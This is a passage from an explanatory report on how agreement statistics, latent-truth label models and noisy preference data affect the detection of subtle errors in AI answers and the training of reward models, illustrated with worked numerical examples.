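The hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of them flawed, shows how missed errors affect these statistics. Each rater catches 30% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, for a total of 48 flagged answers, or 4.8% of the batch.

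Suppose first that the two raters miss errors independently. As before, both catch 9 of the flawed answers (0.3 × 0.3) and both miss 49 (0.7 × 0.7). On sound answers, they both raise a false alarm 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both pass the answer 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time. The expected counts are:

| | Both flag it | Only one flags it | Neither flags it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 flawed answers | 9 | 42 | 49 |
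| 900 sound answers | 0.36 | 35.28 | 864.36 |

They agree on 9 + 49 + 0.36 + 864.36 = 922.72 answers, so Pa is 0.923. For Cohen's kappa:

Pe = 0.048² + 0.952² = 0.909

kappa = (0.923 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) = 0.15

For AC1:

Pe = 2 × 0.048 × 0.952 = 0.091

AC1 = (0.923 − 0.091) / (1 − 0.091) = 0.91

Fleiss' kappa equals Cohen's here because both raters flag the same share of answers, and alpha is within 0.001 of it.

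Now suppose that both raters catch exactly the same 30 flawed answers and miss the same 70, perhaps because they had the same training and know the same facts. Their false alarms are still independent. They now agree on all 100 flawed answers, and on 964.72 answers in total. Each still flags 48 answers, so neither value of Pe changes. Without rounding until the end:

kappa = (0.96472 − 0.90861) / 0.09139 = 0.61

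AC1 = (0.96472 − 0.09139) / 0.90861 = 0.96

| | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Flawed answers that both raters miss | 49 | 70 |
| Flawed answers that at least one rater catches | 51 | 30 |

Every agreement statistic is higher for the second pair, and their kappa is "substantial" on the Landis–Koch scale, compared with "slight" for the first pair. But together the second pair finds only 30 of the flawed answers, while the first pair finds 51, even though the individual raters are no better or worse. A company that used kappa to choose between these pairs would choose the one that misses more flawed answers.

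Agreement can therefore rise while raters together detect fewer errors. This could happen if a company trains its raters from a guide that omits some kinds of error, so that they all look for the same kinds. Real raters can also agree more with one another than with the facts, as Wen and colleagues found in 2024.

Low agreement is still undesirable. Raters who judged every item correctly would always agree, so a kappa of 0.15 correctly indicates that the first pair's verdicts are unreliable. But raters can agree often either because they are accurate or because they miss the same errors, and agreement statistics can't distinguish the two cases.

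### High agreement with a low kappa

The two people in the first pair agree on 92% of answers but have a kappa of only 0.15. Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this problem in 1990. When nearly all verdicts fall in one category, chance agreement is already very high, so there is little room to exceed it and each disagreement lowers kappa sharply.

The effect doesn't require any change in the raters. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, showed that if raters are equally accurate on both kinds of answer, and make their mistakes independently, percent agreement doesn't depend on prevalence at all. Take two fairly good raters who judge 90% of flawed answers and 90% of sound answers correctly. They agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time in any batch, but their kappa falls steeply as errors become rare:

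| Prevalence of errors | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | If one rater flags an answer, chance that the other does too |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 17% |

Comparing kappas from batches with different prevalence can therefore mislead. A company whose model improves may see kappa fall and conclude that its raters have become careless, even though their accuracy hasn't changed. The same effect explains why the raters of Persian idioms in *FFE-Hallu* agreed most often on Qwen3's answers but had their lowest kappa on them.

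It is less clear whether the drop in kappa is a defect, because the last column of the table suggests that it reflects a real problem. At a prevalence of 1%, most flags are false alarms, and a second rater confirms only one in six flags. The verdicts are therefore much less useful for finding flawed answers, even though the raters are as accurate as before.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also pointed out that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when raters differ more in strictness. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 answers. If one flags 60 and the other flags 70, chance agreement is 54% and kappa is 0.13. If one flags 60 and the other only 30, chance agreement drops to 46% and kappa doubles to 0.26. Fleiss' kappa avoids this because it uses the raters' average flagging rate for both.

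### Does AC1 repair kappa?

Gwet designed AC1 to behave better when one category dominates. He argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every verdict as a possible guess. In his model, raters guess only on answers they can't decide, and pick either verdict with equal probability. Nobody can observe which verdicts are guesses, so he estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts are split. A group that flags half the answers could have guessed often, but one that flags 4.8% could not. If p is the share of answers flagged, the estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p). Two verdicts match half the time when at least one is a guess, so the chance agreement, Pe, is half that share, or 2p(1 − p).

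Gwet's leading example has two raters who sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 118 of them, or 94.4%. Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, which he considers absurd for raters who agree so often, while AC1 is 0.94. The example is less convincing in light of the full table, which shows that one rater put two people in the rare category and the other put five different people there. If the rare category were "flawed", these raters would have reported seven errors and agreed on none of them, so a score around zero seems fair if the goal is to find errors.

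AC1 varies less than kappa when raters mostly agree. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases when judging one personality disorder. Their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1, and their AC1 scores from 0.757 to 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 0.5, however uneven the verdicts are.

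Vach and Gerke (2023) make the most direct criticism in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same flag rate *disagree*. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. For the same percent agreement, AC1 rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even though lopsided verdicts make chance agreement more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each put 90% of cases in the same category and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

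If two people each flagged 48 of the 1,000 answers in the batch at random, they would agree on about 91% of the batch, and their AC1 would be 0.90. The first pair of raters, who read the answers and caught 30% of the errors, had an AC1 of 0.91.

Gwet also claims that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measures bias against a "true" value defined by his own coin-toss model, so AC1 unsurprisingly comes closer to it. The model also suits subtle errors poorly, because it assumes that any verdict that isn't a guess is correct. A rater can read `[[]] * n`, feel sure that it works and wrongly pass it without guessing.

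Vach and Gerke reject applying the Landis–Koch labels to AC1, but leave open whether it could have a separate use with its own scale of interpretation. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also rejects the labels for AC1, though it counts AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage. The chance-corrected figures from Hosking and colleagues, 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, are AC1 values, so those labels shouldn't be applied to them.

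Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes part of kappa's popularity to the lack of alternatives in statistical software. For rare subtle errors, kappa is still more informative than AC1, because it is close to zero when raters can't agree on which answers are flawed. But neither statistic solves the most important problem here, since both rise when raters miss the same errors.

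### Agreement on marked words

When raters mark the exact words that are wrong, percent agreement is almost meaningless. Suppose one rater marks a ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word answer and another marks only four of those ten words. They agree on 994 words, or 99.4%, but 990 of those are words that neither rater marked.

Researchers therefore usually measure the overlap between the raters' marks with an F1 score, which ignores the words neither rater marked. Here F1 is twice the number of words both raters marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked, or 2 × 4 / (10 + 4) = 0.57. Cohen's kappa, calculated word by word, is also 0.57. The two scores converge when unmarked words far outnumber marked ones, because the raters would then rarely mark the same word by chance.

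Belikova and Rykov's results suggest that raters may get a low score only because they disagree about where an error begins and ends. Counting any overlap between two marks as a match would give the raters in the example full credit, but it would also reward a rater who marks whole paragraphs. No measure of overlap can detect a false sentence that both raters leave unmarked.

### What to report beside an agreement figure

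Readers need to know how common errors are to interpret any of these statistics. The share of answers that raters flag is easy to report, but it can differ from the share that are flawed. In the batch of 1,000 answers, each rater flags 4.8% when 10% are flawed. Estimating the true share requires checking a random sample more carefully, including answers that every rater passed.

It also helps to report agreement separately for "flawed" and "sound" verdicts, a remedy that Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in a companion paper. If both raters flag a answers and exactly one rater flags b answers, agreement on "flawed" is:

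2a / (2a + b)

Agreement on "sound" uses the same formula, except that a counts the answers that both raters pass. For the pair with independent misses, a is 9.36 for "flawed" and b is 77.28, so they agree on 19% of "flawed" verdicts and 96% of "sound" ones. Their overall agreement of 92% comes almost entirely from answers that both pass. The pair with identical misses agrees on 63% of "flawed" verdicts and 98% of "sound" ones.

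The second pair still looks better when the figure is split this way, because these rates measure whether the raters' verdicts agree, not whether they are correct. To expose shared misses, researchers have to test raters on known errors, whether found by automatic tests or expert review or planted deliberately. The report should give the share of these errors that each rater catches, the share that at least one catches, and the share that all of them miss, along with the false alarm rate on answers known to be sound.

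Such a test needs a fair number of known errors. With 50, a measured catch rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 100, the margin is about 9 points. Some of the known errors should also be ones that raters didn't find.

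## Can the true label be recovered from raters who err?

Testing raters on known errors is expensive, and most companies have far more ordinary ratings than test results. A latent-truth model uses only the ordinary ratings. It treats the correct label of each answer as hidden, and estimates both the labels and each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among several raters. The method works well if raters err independently, but if they miss the same errors, the estimates can be badly wrong, and there may be no sign of this in the labels.

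### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known model of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Applied to AI answers, their model has one number for the prevalence of errors, π, and an error table for each rater. For the rater in the hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, the table is:

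| | Rater reports an error | Rater reports nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed answer | 30% | 70% |
| Sound answer | 2% | 98% |

The model also assumes that raters are independent given the truth. Among flawed answers, knowing that one rater reported an error tells us nothing about whether another rater did, and the same goes for sound answers. For three raters, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities of the verdicts they gave if the answer is flawed, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the probabilities of the same verdicts if it is sound. Then:

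P(verdicts) = π × a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − π) × b₁b₂b₃

The likelihood of a batch is the product of these probabilities over all its answers. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error tables that maximize the likelihood.

If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's mistakes, and if we knew the error tables, we could work out how likely each answer is to be flawed. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure, starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

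Suppose raters A, B and C judge ten answers. The last two columns show the estimated chance, after one and two expectation steps, that each answer is flawed.

| Answers | A | B | C | First step | Second step |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | flag | flag | flag | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | flag | flag | pass | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | pass | pass | flag | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | 1.5% | 0.6% |

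The starting guess here is that half the answers are flawed and that every rater catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. A flag is then four times as likely on a flawed answer as on a sound one, so in the expectation step each flag multiplies the odds that the answer is flawed by 4, and each pass divides them by 4. Three flags give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. Two flags and a pass give 4 to 1, or 80%.

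The maximisation step counts each answer as partly flawed, in proportion to its probability of being flawed. The ten probabilities add up to 4.03, so the new estimate of prevalence is 40%. The four answers that A flagged account for 3.57 of the 4.03, which gives A a hit rate of 89%. The remaining 0.43 of A's four flags falls on the 5.97 answers counted as sound, which gives a false alarm rate of 7%. B has the same rates. C has a hit rate of 59% and a false alarm rate of 27%.

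The next expectation step uses these new rates, so it gives more weight to A's and B's verdicts and less to C's. After many repetitions, the estimates settle on 40% flawed answers, with A and B never wrong and C catching only half the errors. The only evidence that A and B are this accurate is that they always agree, and the table would be the same if B had copied A's verdicts without reading anything.

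### Hard items and careless raters

In the Dawid–Skene model, a rater is equally likely to catch every flawed answer, whereas subtle errors are by definition harder to catch than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, addressed this in 2009 with a model called GLAD, which gives each item a difficulty as well as giving each rater an ability:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

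Here α is the rater's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. When α and β are both 1, the rater is right 73% of the time. In a simulation where half the items were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. On 160 photographs of smiles that crowd workers labeled genuine or polite, GLAD agreed with two trained experts 78% of the time, while the majority vote agreed with them 72% of the time.

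GLAD's idea of difficulty doesn't suit subtle errors, however. As an item gets harder, β approaches zero and a rater's chance of labeling it correctly falls toward 50%. It can fall below 50% only if the rater has negative ability, which would make them wrong more often than right on every item. But when an error is subtle, most raters confidently pass the answer. If ten equally able raters each have a 30% chance of catching an error, about three will flag the answer and seven will pass it, and GLAD's best estimate will be that the answer is sound and somewhat difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD also assumes misses and false alarms are equally likely, which is far from true of the hypothetical rater.

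Careless raters are the concern of Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. They wanted to identify crowd workers who click through tasks for the money. In their model, a rater either gives the true label or "spams", meaning that they pick a label without regard to the truth. If θ is the share of items on which the rater is trustworthy and s is the chance that they report an error when spamming, then:

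hit rate = θ + (1 − θ)s

false alarm rate = (1 − θ)s

Across three language tasks, the estimated θ had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' true accuracy. Raters' average Cohen's kappa with the other raters was a less reliable guide, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.80.

For the rater in the batch of 1,000 answers, subtracting the second equation from the first gives θ = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. MACE would therefore estimate that this person spams on 72% of answers and passes almost all of those. It would give the same estimate for someone who skipped most of the batch and for someone who read every line but didn't know that `[[]] * n` repeats one list. Hovy and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to assume raters who try always succeed, but they did so to keep the model simple. MACE also assumes that the possible labels are equally common, which is a poor fit when errors are rare.

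MACE users can keep only the labels in which the model has the most confidence. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, dropping the least certain quarter of items raised accuracy from 93% to 98%. This filtering helps if raters' mistakes lead them to disagree. But if every rater misses the same error and passes the answer, that answer would be among the last to be dropped.

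### Three raters who all pass an answer

Suppose that three raters, all with the error table above, judge the batch of 1,000 answers, and that 100 of the answers are flawed. If the raters miss errors independently, all three pass a flawed answer with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. If they all catch the same 30 errors, they all pass the other 70. Their false alarms are independent in both cases. The expected counts are:

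| | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three flag the answer | 2.7 | 30.0 |
| Two flag it | 20.0 | 1.1 |
| One flags it | 96.0 | 51.9 |
| Nobody flags it | 881.4 | 917.1 |
| Flawed answers that nobody flags | 34.3 | 70.0 |
| Chance that an answer nobody flags is flawed | 3.9% | 7.6% |

An answer that one rater passes has a 7.4% chance of containing an error. If two more raters also pass it, and their misses are independent, that chance falls by nearly half. If all three raters miss the same errors, the chance rises slightly, because the extra raters catch no new errors but wrongly flag some sound answers, leaving fewer sound answers among those that all three pass.

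The company sees only the top four rows. For three raters, Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out formulas that give the independence model's estimates directly, without the EM algorithm. They are simpler when the raters all have the same rates. Let p be the share of answers that one rater flags, p₂ the share that a given pair both flag, and p₃ the share that all three flag:

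c = p₂ − p²

t = p₃ − 3p·p₂ + 2p³

V = t / c^1.5

π(1 − π) = 1 / (4 + V²)

hit rate = p + √(c(1 − π)/π)

The quantity c measures how far a pair of raters agree beyond chance, and t does the same for all three together. Errors appear rarer as V increases.

If raters miss errors independently, p is 0.048, p₂ is 0.00936 and p₃ is 0.00271. V is then 2.67, which gives the correct values for π (10%) and the hit rate (30%). Three unreliable raters are therefore enough to recover both values without gold labels.

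If the raters all miss the same errors, p is still 0.048, but p₂ rises to 0.03036 and p₃ to 0.03001. V is now 5.50, which puts π at 3.0% and the hit rate at 99.9%. The model's estimate is therefore 30 flawed answers and almost no misses, when in fact 100 answers are flawed and raters miss 70% of them. For an answer that all three raters passed, the estimated chance of an error is less than one in a billion, while the true chance is 7.6%.

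This happens because the independence assumption attributes all agreement beyond chance to the true label. Thirty answers have three flags and hardly any have two, so those 30 look like the complete set of flawed answers. The wrong estimates reproduce the observed counts exactly, so no test of the model's fit can expose them. Pepe and Janes point out that data from three raters can't show whether the independence assumption holds.

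### Two cases where the truth was available

Researchers have occasionally fitted the independence model to data whose true labels they also knew. Pepe and Janes used three hearing tests on 666 people whose hearing status was known. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about bad grades and compared the replies with university records. In these studies, a miss is a hearing-impaired person who passes the test, or a graduate who got a D or an F but doesn't admit it.

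| Test or question | True miss rate | Model's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hearing test 1 | 34% | 16% |
| Hearing test 2 | 38% | 24% |
| Hearing test 3 | 25% | 10% |
| "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F'?" | 26% | 2% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 59% | 45% |
| "What was the worst grade you ever received?" | 25% | 1% |

All six estimates are too low. The graduates are more like raters who miss the same error, since someone who hides a bad grade in one answer will probably hide it in the next. The three replies then agree, and the model counts the agreement as accuracy.

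The model still correctly identified the second question, which Kreuter and colleagues had deliberately made vague, as the worst of the three. It also estimated that 55% of the graduates had received a D or an F, which was closer to the 60% in the records than the result from any single question, the highest of which was 46%. Kreuter and colleagues conclude that such models can identify a bad question, but that nobody should take the estimated error rates literally. A company might similarly use such a model to compare raters, as long as it doesn't treat the estimates as the raters' actual miss rates.

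Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why the estimates tend to be too low. The model divides the cases into two hidden classes, which need not match the truth. Building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, he shows that under fairly general conditions the fitted classes are in effect the ones that make the raters look most accurate. In the batch with identical misses, one class contains the errors that raters notice and the other contains everything else.

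### Models that allow correlated raters

One remedy is to drop the assumption that raters err independently. Spencer describes models that add a random quantity for each case, such as the strength of the evidence in a trial, which raises or lowers every rater's chance of being right. These models can account for raters missing the same hard cases, so they don't have to treat all agreement as a sign of accuracy.

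Another approach links the raters directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. If y is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is flawed becomes:

b + Σ aⱼyⱼ + Σ bⱼₖyⱼyₖ

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second adds a term for each pair of raters who both flag the answer. If two raters usually raise the same false alarms, their pair term is negative, so their two flags together count for less than the sum of their individual weights.

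Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this method on AI judges, whose mistakes often coincide. With six judges, the method raised accuracy over a weighted vote from 82% to 90% in deciding whether a passage answered a question, and from 72% to 79% in spotting toxic comments. The task closest to finding subtle errors was telling correct news summaries from altered ones containing factual inconsistencies. Accuracy on that task rose from 61% to only 68%, where guessing would score about 50% because about half the summaries were correct. The toxicity result also depends on human raters, because each comment's "true" label was the view of at least half the people who had judged it.

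These models replace one assumption with another, because a researcher has to choose how difficulty varies between answers or which raters influence each other. The estimated number of errors depends on that choice. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), summarising work by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, says that it is generally "nearly impossible" to distinguish between the competing models from the data. Yet the models may give quite different estimates of how many errors nobody has noticed.

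### Counting unseen errors from the overlap

Capture-recapture is a simpler way to estimate that number. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

With two raters, an error that the first rater catches is a marked fish. If the raters catch n₁ and n₂ real errors and have m in common, the estimated total is:

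N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The earlier pair with independent misses each caught 30 errors and had 9 in common, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 9 = 100, which correctly implies 49 unseen errors. If their misses were identical, they would have all 30 catches in common, and the estimate would be 30 × 30 / 30 = 30, implying that no errors were left to find when 70 remained.

The method can also overestimate the number of errors. If one rater is good at checking facts and the other at checking code, they may catch only 3 of the same errors, which raises the estimate to 300. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. Even if the raters are independent, the overlap could easily be 7 or 11 instead of 9 by chance, which would change the estimate to 129 or 82.

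Someone also has to confirm that each flagged answer is actually flawed. If the formula uses all 48 of each rater's flags, including false alarms, with about 9.4 in common, it estimates 246 flawed answers.

### What labels alone can't reveal

Suppose raters can't tell a certain kind of flawed answer from a sound one, so they flag 2% of each for irrelevant reasons. Batches of the same size with 0, 70 or 300 of these flawed answers would then produce the same pattern of labels, and no calculation on the labels could distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Hiring more raters would make the estimate of the 2% flag rate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal how many answers are flawed.

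Extra assumptions can make up for missing data, but they need to be justified. For example, two raters' verdicts provide three independent numbers, as Spencer notes, which is too few to fit even the independence model, with its five unknowns. One well-known solution uses two groups of cases and assumes that errors are more common in one group but equally easy to catch in both. A company might try this with answers from an old AI model and a new one, but the new model's errors are probably subtler, which would break the second assumption. When Kreuter and colleagues used groups that met neither assumption, one analysis put the miss rate for their worst question at 0%, when the true rate was 59%.

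The published applications from 2025 and 2026 mostly combine labels from AI models, and none seems to have tested these methods on human raters looking for subtle errors in AI answers. Several discuss the same difficulty, though:

- *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), on checking companies' financial reports, points out that Dawid–Skene, GLAD and MACE all assume independent raters, and that AI raters with similar training break the assumption.
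- *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the uncertainty in the Dawid–Skene model's labels to predict which verdicts of AI judges are wrong. It notes that a simpler score, based on how evenly the votes split, is zero for every unanimous panel, right or wrong.
- *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) accepts that people may make similar errors on long or difficult texts. It therefore assumes only that raters are independent given the text itself. But if nearly everyone misses the error in a particular text, their verdicts can be independent in this sense and still nearly all be wrong.

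*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid–Skene or GLAD when, among other conditions, kappa between AI models is below 0.4. Applied to human raters, this rule would select the pair with independent misses (kappa 0.15), and the model would work for such raters. It would exclude the pair with identical misses (kappa 0.61), which avoids a misleading estimate but leaves their 70 shared misses uncorrected. Such misses may be common when errors are rare, since Epping and colleagues found that raters then tend to lean toward "no" together.

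### Adding outside evidence

A company can solve the identifiability problem only with evidence that doesn't come from the same raters' verdicts, such as planted errors, automatic tests or checks by unhurried experts. It may not need much of this evidence. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd found that once even a small percentage of cases have a gold label, the estimated error rates hardly depend on which model of correlated raters the researcher chooses. *Whose Vote Should Count More* describes how to set the labels of known items in GLAD before estimating the rest. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which examines code comments, used 400 human gold labels to set the starting values of a Dawid–Skene model with only two AI raters.

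Planted errors and answers known to be sound measure a rater's hit rate h and false alarm rate f directly. If the rater flags a share p of ordinary answers, the prevalence is:

π = (p − f) / (h − f)

For the hypothetical rater, the estimate is (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 10%. It doesn't depend on whether other raters miss the same errors, but it does assume that planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. If the rater caught 50% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the estimate would be 5.8%.

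Experts can avoid that problem by checking natural answers, including ones that every rater passed. In the batch with identical misses, 917 answers have no flags. An expert who checked a random 100 of them and caught every error would find about eight. That would imply roughly 70 errors among the 917, with a standard error of about 23. This estimate is imprecise, but it would easily rule out the independence model's estimate, under which the expert should find no errors.

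An AI judge may save some of the experts' time. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI judge rate every answer and a person review a random sample, then using the differences between their ratings on that sample to correct the AI judge's average. If the AI ratings account for 70% of the variation in the human ones, 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings are about as informative as 200 human reviews alone.

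A company could use the same design with ordinary raters in place of the AI judge and experts in place of the human reviewers, but the saving would be much smaller. The verdicts of a rater who catches 30% of errors account for only about 15% of the variation in whether answers are flawed, so by Kim's formula, using them would reduce the number of expert reviews by at most 15%.

Kim treats the human reviews as correct, and any such design inherits the mistakes of whoever supplies the gold labels. If the expert in the example catches only 60% of the errors in the sample, the estimate falls from 70 hidden errors to about 42. An expert who has forgotten how Python repeats lists will approve `[[]] * n`, just as the raters did. A test that changes one inner list and then checks the others would catch the fault whatever the expert remembers, but only if someone thinks to write it.

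## What does a reward model learn from raters who miss subtle errors?

Developers usually train a reward model on raters' choices without testing whether those choices are right, so some of them are wrong. The harm depends partly on how many are wrong, but more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If raters make mistakes at random, the reward model still learns which answer is better, but less clearly. If they keep overlooking one kind of error, it can learn to score answers with that error above better ones.

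### Slips that average out

Suppose that careful raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability P, but that each choice has a probability e of going into the records the wrong way round, because somebody clicked the wrong button. A then wins a recorded comparison either when raters prefer it and nobody slips, or when they prefer B and somebody does:

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

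If P is 90% and e is 20%, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and A's best-fitting lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 2.20 points to 1.05. If e is 40%, A wins 58% and leads by 0.32 points. A stays ahead as long as e is below one half.

More data can make up for this kind of noise, but the amount needed rises steeply as more labels are flipped. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), show that when the two sides of a comparison are hard for a model to separate, the number of examples it needs grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That means about 6 times as many examples with 30% of labels flipped as with none, and 25 times as many with 40%.

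Developers can even undo random flips if they know how common they are. Solving the formula above for P turns the recorded 74% back into 90%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build this correction into the penalty used to train the reward model:

penalty = −ln[(exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)]

Here d is the lead of the answer the rater chose, and a is e/(1 − e). When a is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty. Otherwise, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model's current scores has almost no influence, because it is probably a slip.

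According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise in preference data typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to noise that varies between prompts, but they still assume that raters are right more often than wrong on every prompt, which can be false when errors are subtle.

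### When the flawed answer wins

Suppose a rater compares a sound answer with one that contains a subtle error. The rater notices the error with probability q and then always picks the sound answer. Otherwise the rater chooses by style, and the flawed answer wins with probability s. The rater therefore picks the flawed answer with probability (1 − q)s. If q is 30%, as for the raters in the batch of 1,000 answers, the result depends on how appealing the flawed answer is:

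| Chance that the flawed answer wins on style | One rater picks it | A majority of five independent raters picks it | Its lead in the reward model's scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 42% | 35% | −0.32 |
| 80% | 56% | 61% | +0.24 |

The order reverses when s exceeds 1/(2(1 − q)), which is 71% here. Adding raters then makes the result worse, because voting strengthens the majority view, which is now the wrong one. Adding comparisons doesn't help, since it only measures the wrong lead more precisely.

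If raters catch at least half of the errors, no advantage in style can reverse the order. With s at 80%, a catch rate above 37.5% is enough, so a fairly small improvement in detection could decide whether the reward model learns the right order. The 80% is invented but not absurd, since Hosking and colleagues found that answers that sounded more assertive received higher quality scores.

Correcting for random flips makes the error worse here. A developer who assumes that raters mislabel 40% of comparisons at random would adjust the flawed answer's share of preferences from the recorded 56% to 80%.

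A dataset's overall noise rate can also hide the problem. Suppose that 10% of the pairs set a polished but flawed answer against a sound one, and that raters choose wrongly in 56% of those pairs and 5% of the others. Only about 10% of all labels are wrong, but a reward model that learns the majority's preference for each kind of pair will rank the polished, flawed answer above the sound one every time.

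*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about raters who work under stress. If the conditions push raters' judgments in one direction, averaging won't remove the shift, even when the raters are independent. If the raters share those conditions, their errors may also be correlated, and checks based on agreement won't remove the bias. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment, but averaging also fails to remove the shift from anything else that pushes raters in one direction, including a response's polished style.

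A reward model learns from all the pairs together, however, so it may learn from other pairs that errors are bad. Suppose the flawed answer is the more polished one in half the pairs, where it wins on style 80% of the time, and the plainer one in the other half, where it wins on style 20% of the time. Raters then pick the flawed answer in 56% of the first half and 14% of the second. A reward model that adds a bonus for style and subtracts a penalty for errors fits both figures with a bonus of 1.03 points and a penalty of 0.79. It penalises errors, but still scores a polished flawed answer 0.24 points above a plain sound one.

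This assumes that the reward model can recognise the error. If it can't, only the style bonus is left.

The strength of raters' preferences can also change which answer ranks higher. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", including one that gives strong preferences up to three times the weight of slight ones. In the example where 42% of raters pick the flawed answer, the raters who notice the error may consider it minor and mark only a slight preference. If everyone else marks a strong one, the flawed answer gets 52.5% of the total weight and ranks higher. If those who notice the error mark a strong preference and the others a slight one, the flawed answer gets only 26%.

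### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have mostly studied the milder fault. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and added known amounts of error to the preferences derived from them. They trained a smaller language model directly on these preferences, for summarising and for dialogue, and measured how often its answers beat the ones it gave before this training.

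Below 30% noise, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise and found that they did about equal damage at the same noise rate. One flipped labels at random, another flipped them more often when two answers had similar scores, and the third added random errors to the scores themselves. In all three, the better answer is still more likely to win a comparison at any noise rate below 50%. The experiment therefore doesn't cover cases where raters usually choose the worse answer.

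The same limit applies to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), which describes reward models trained on four public datasets with randomly flipped labels. The paper reports that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy.

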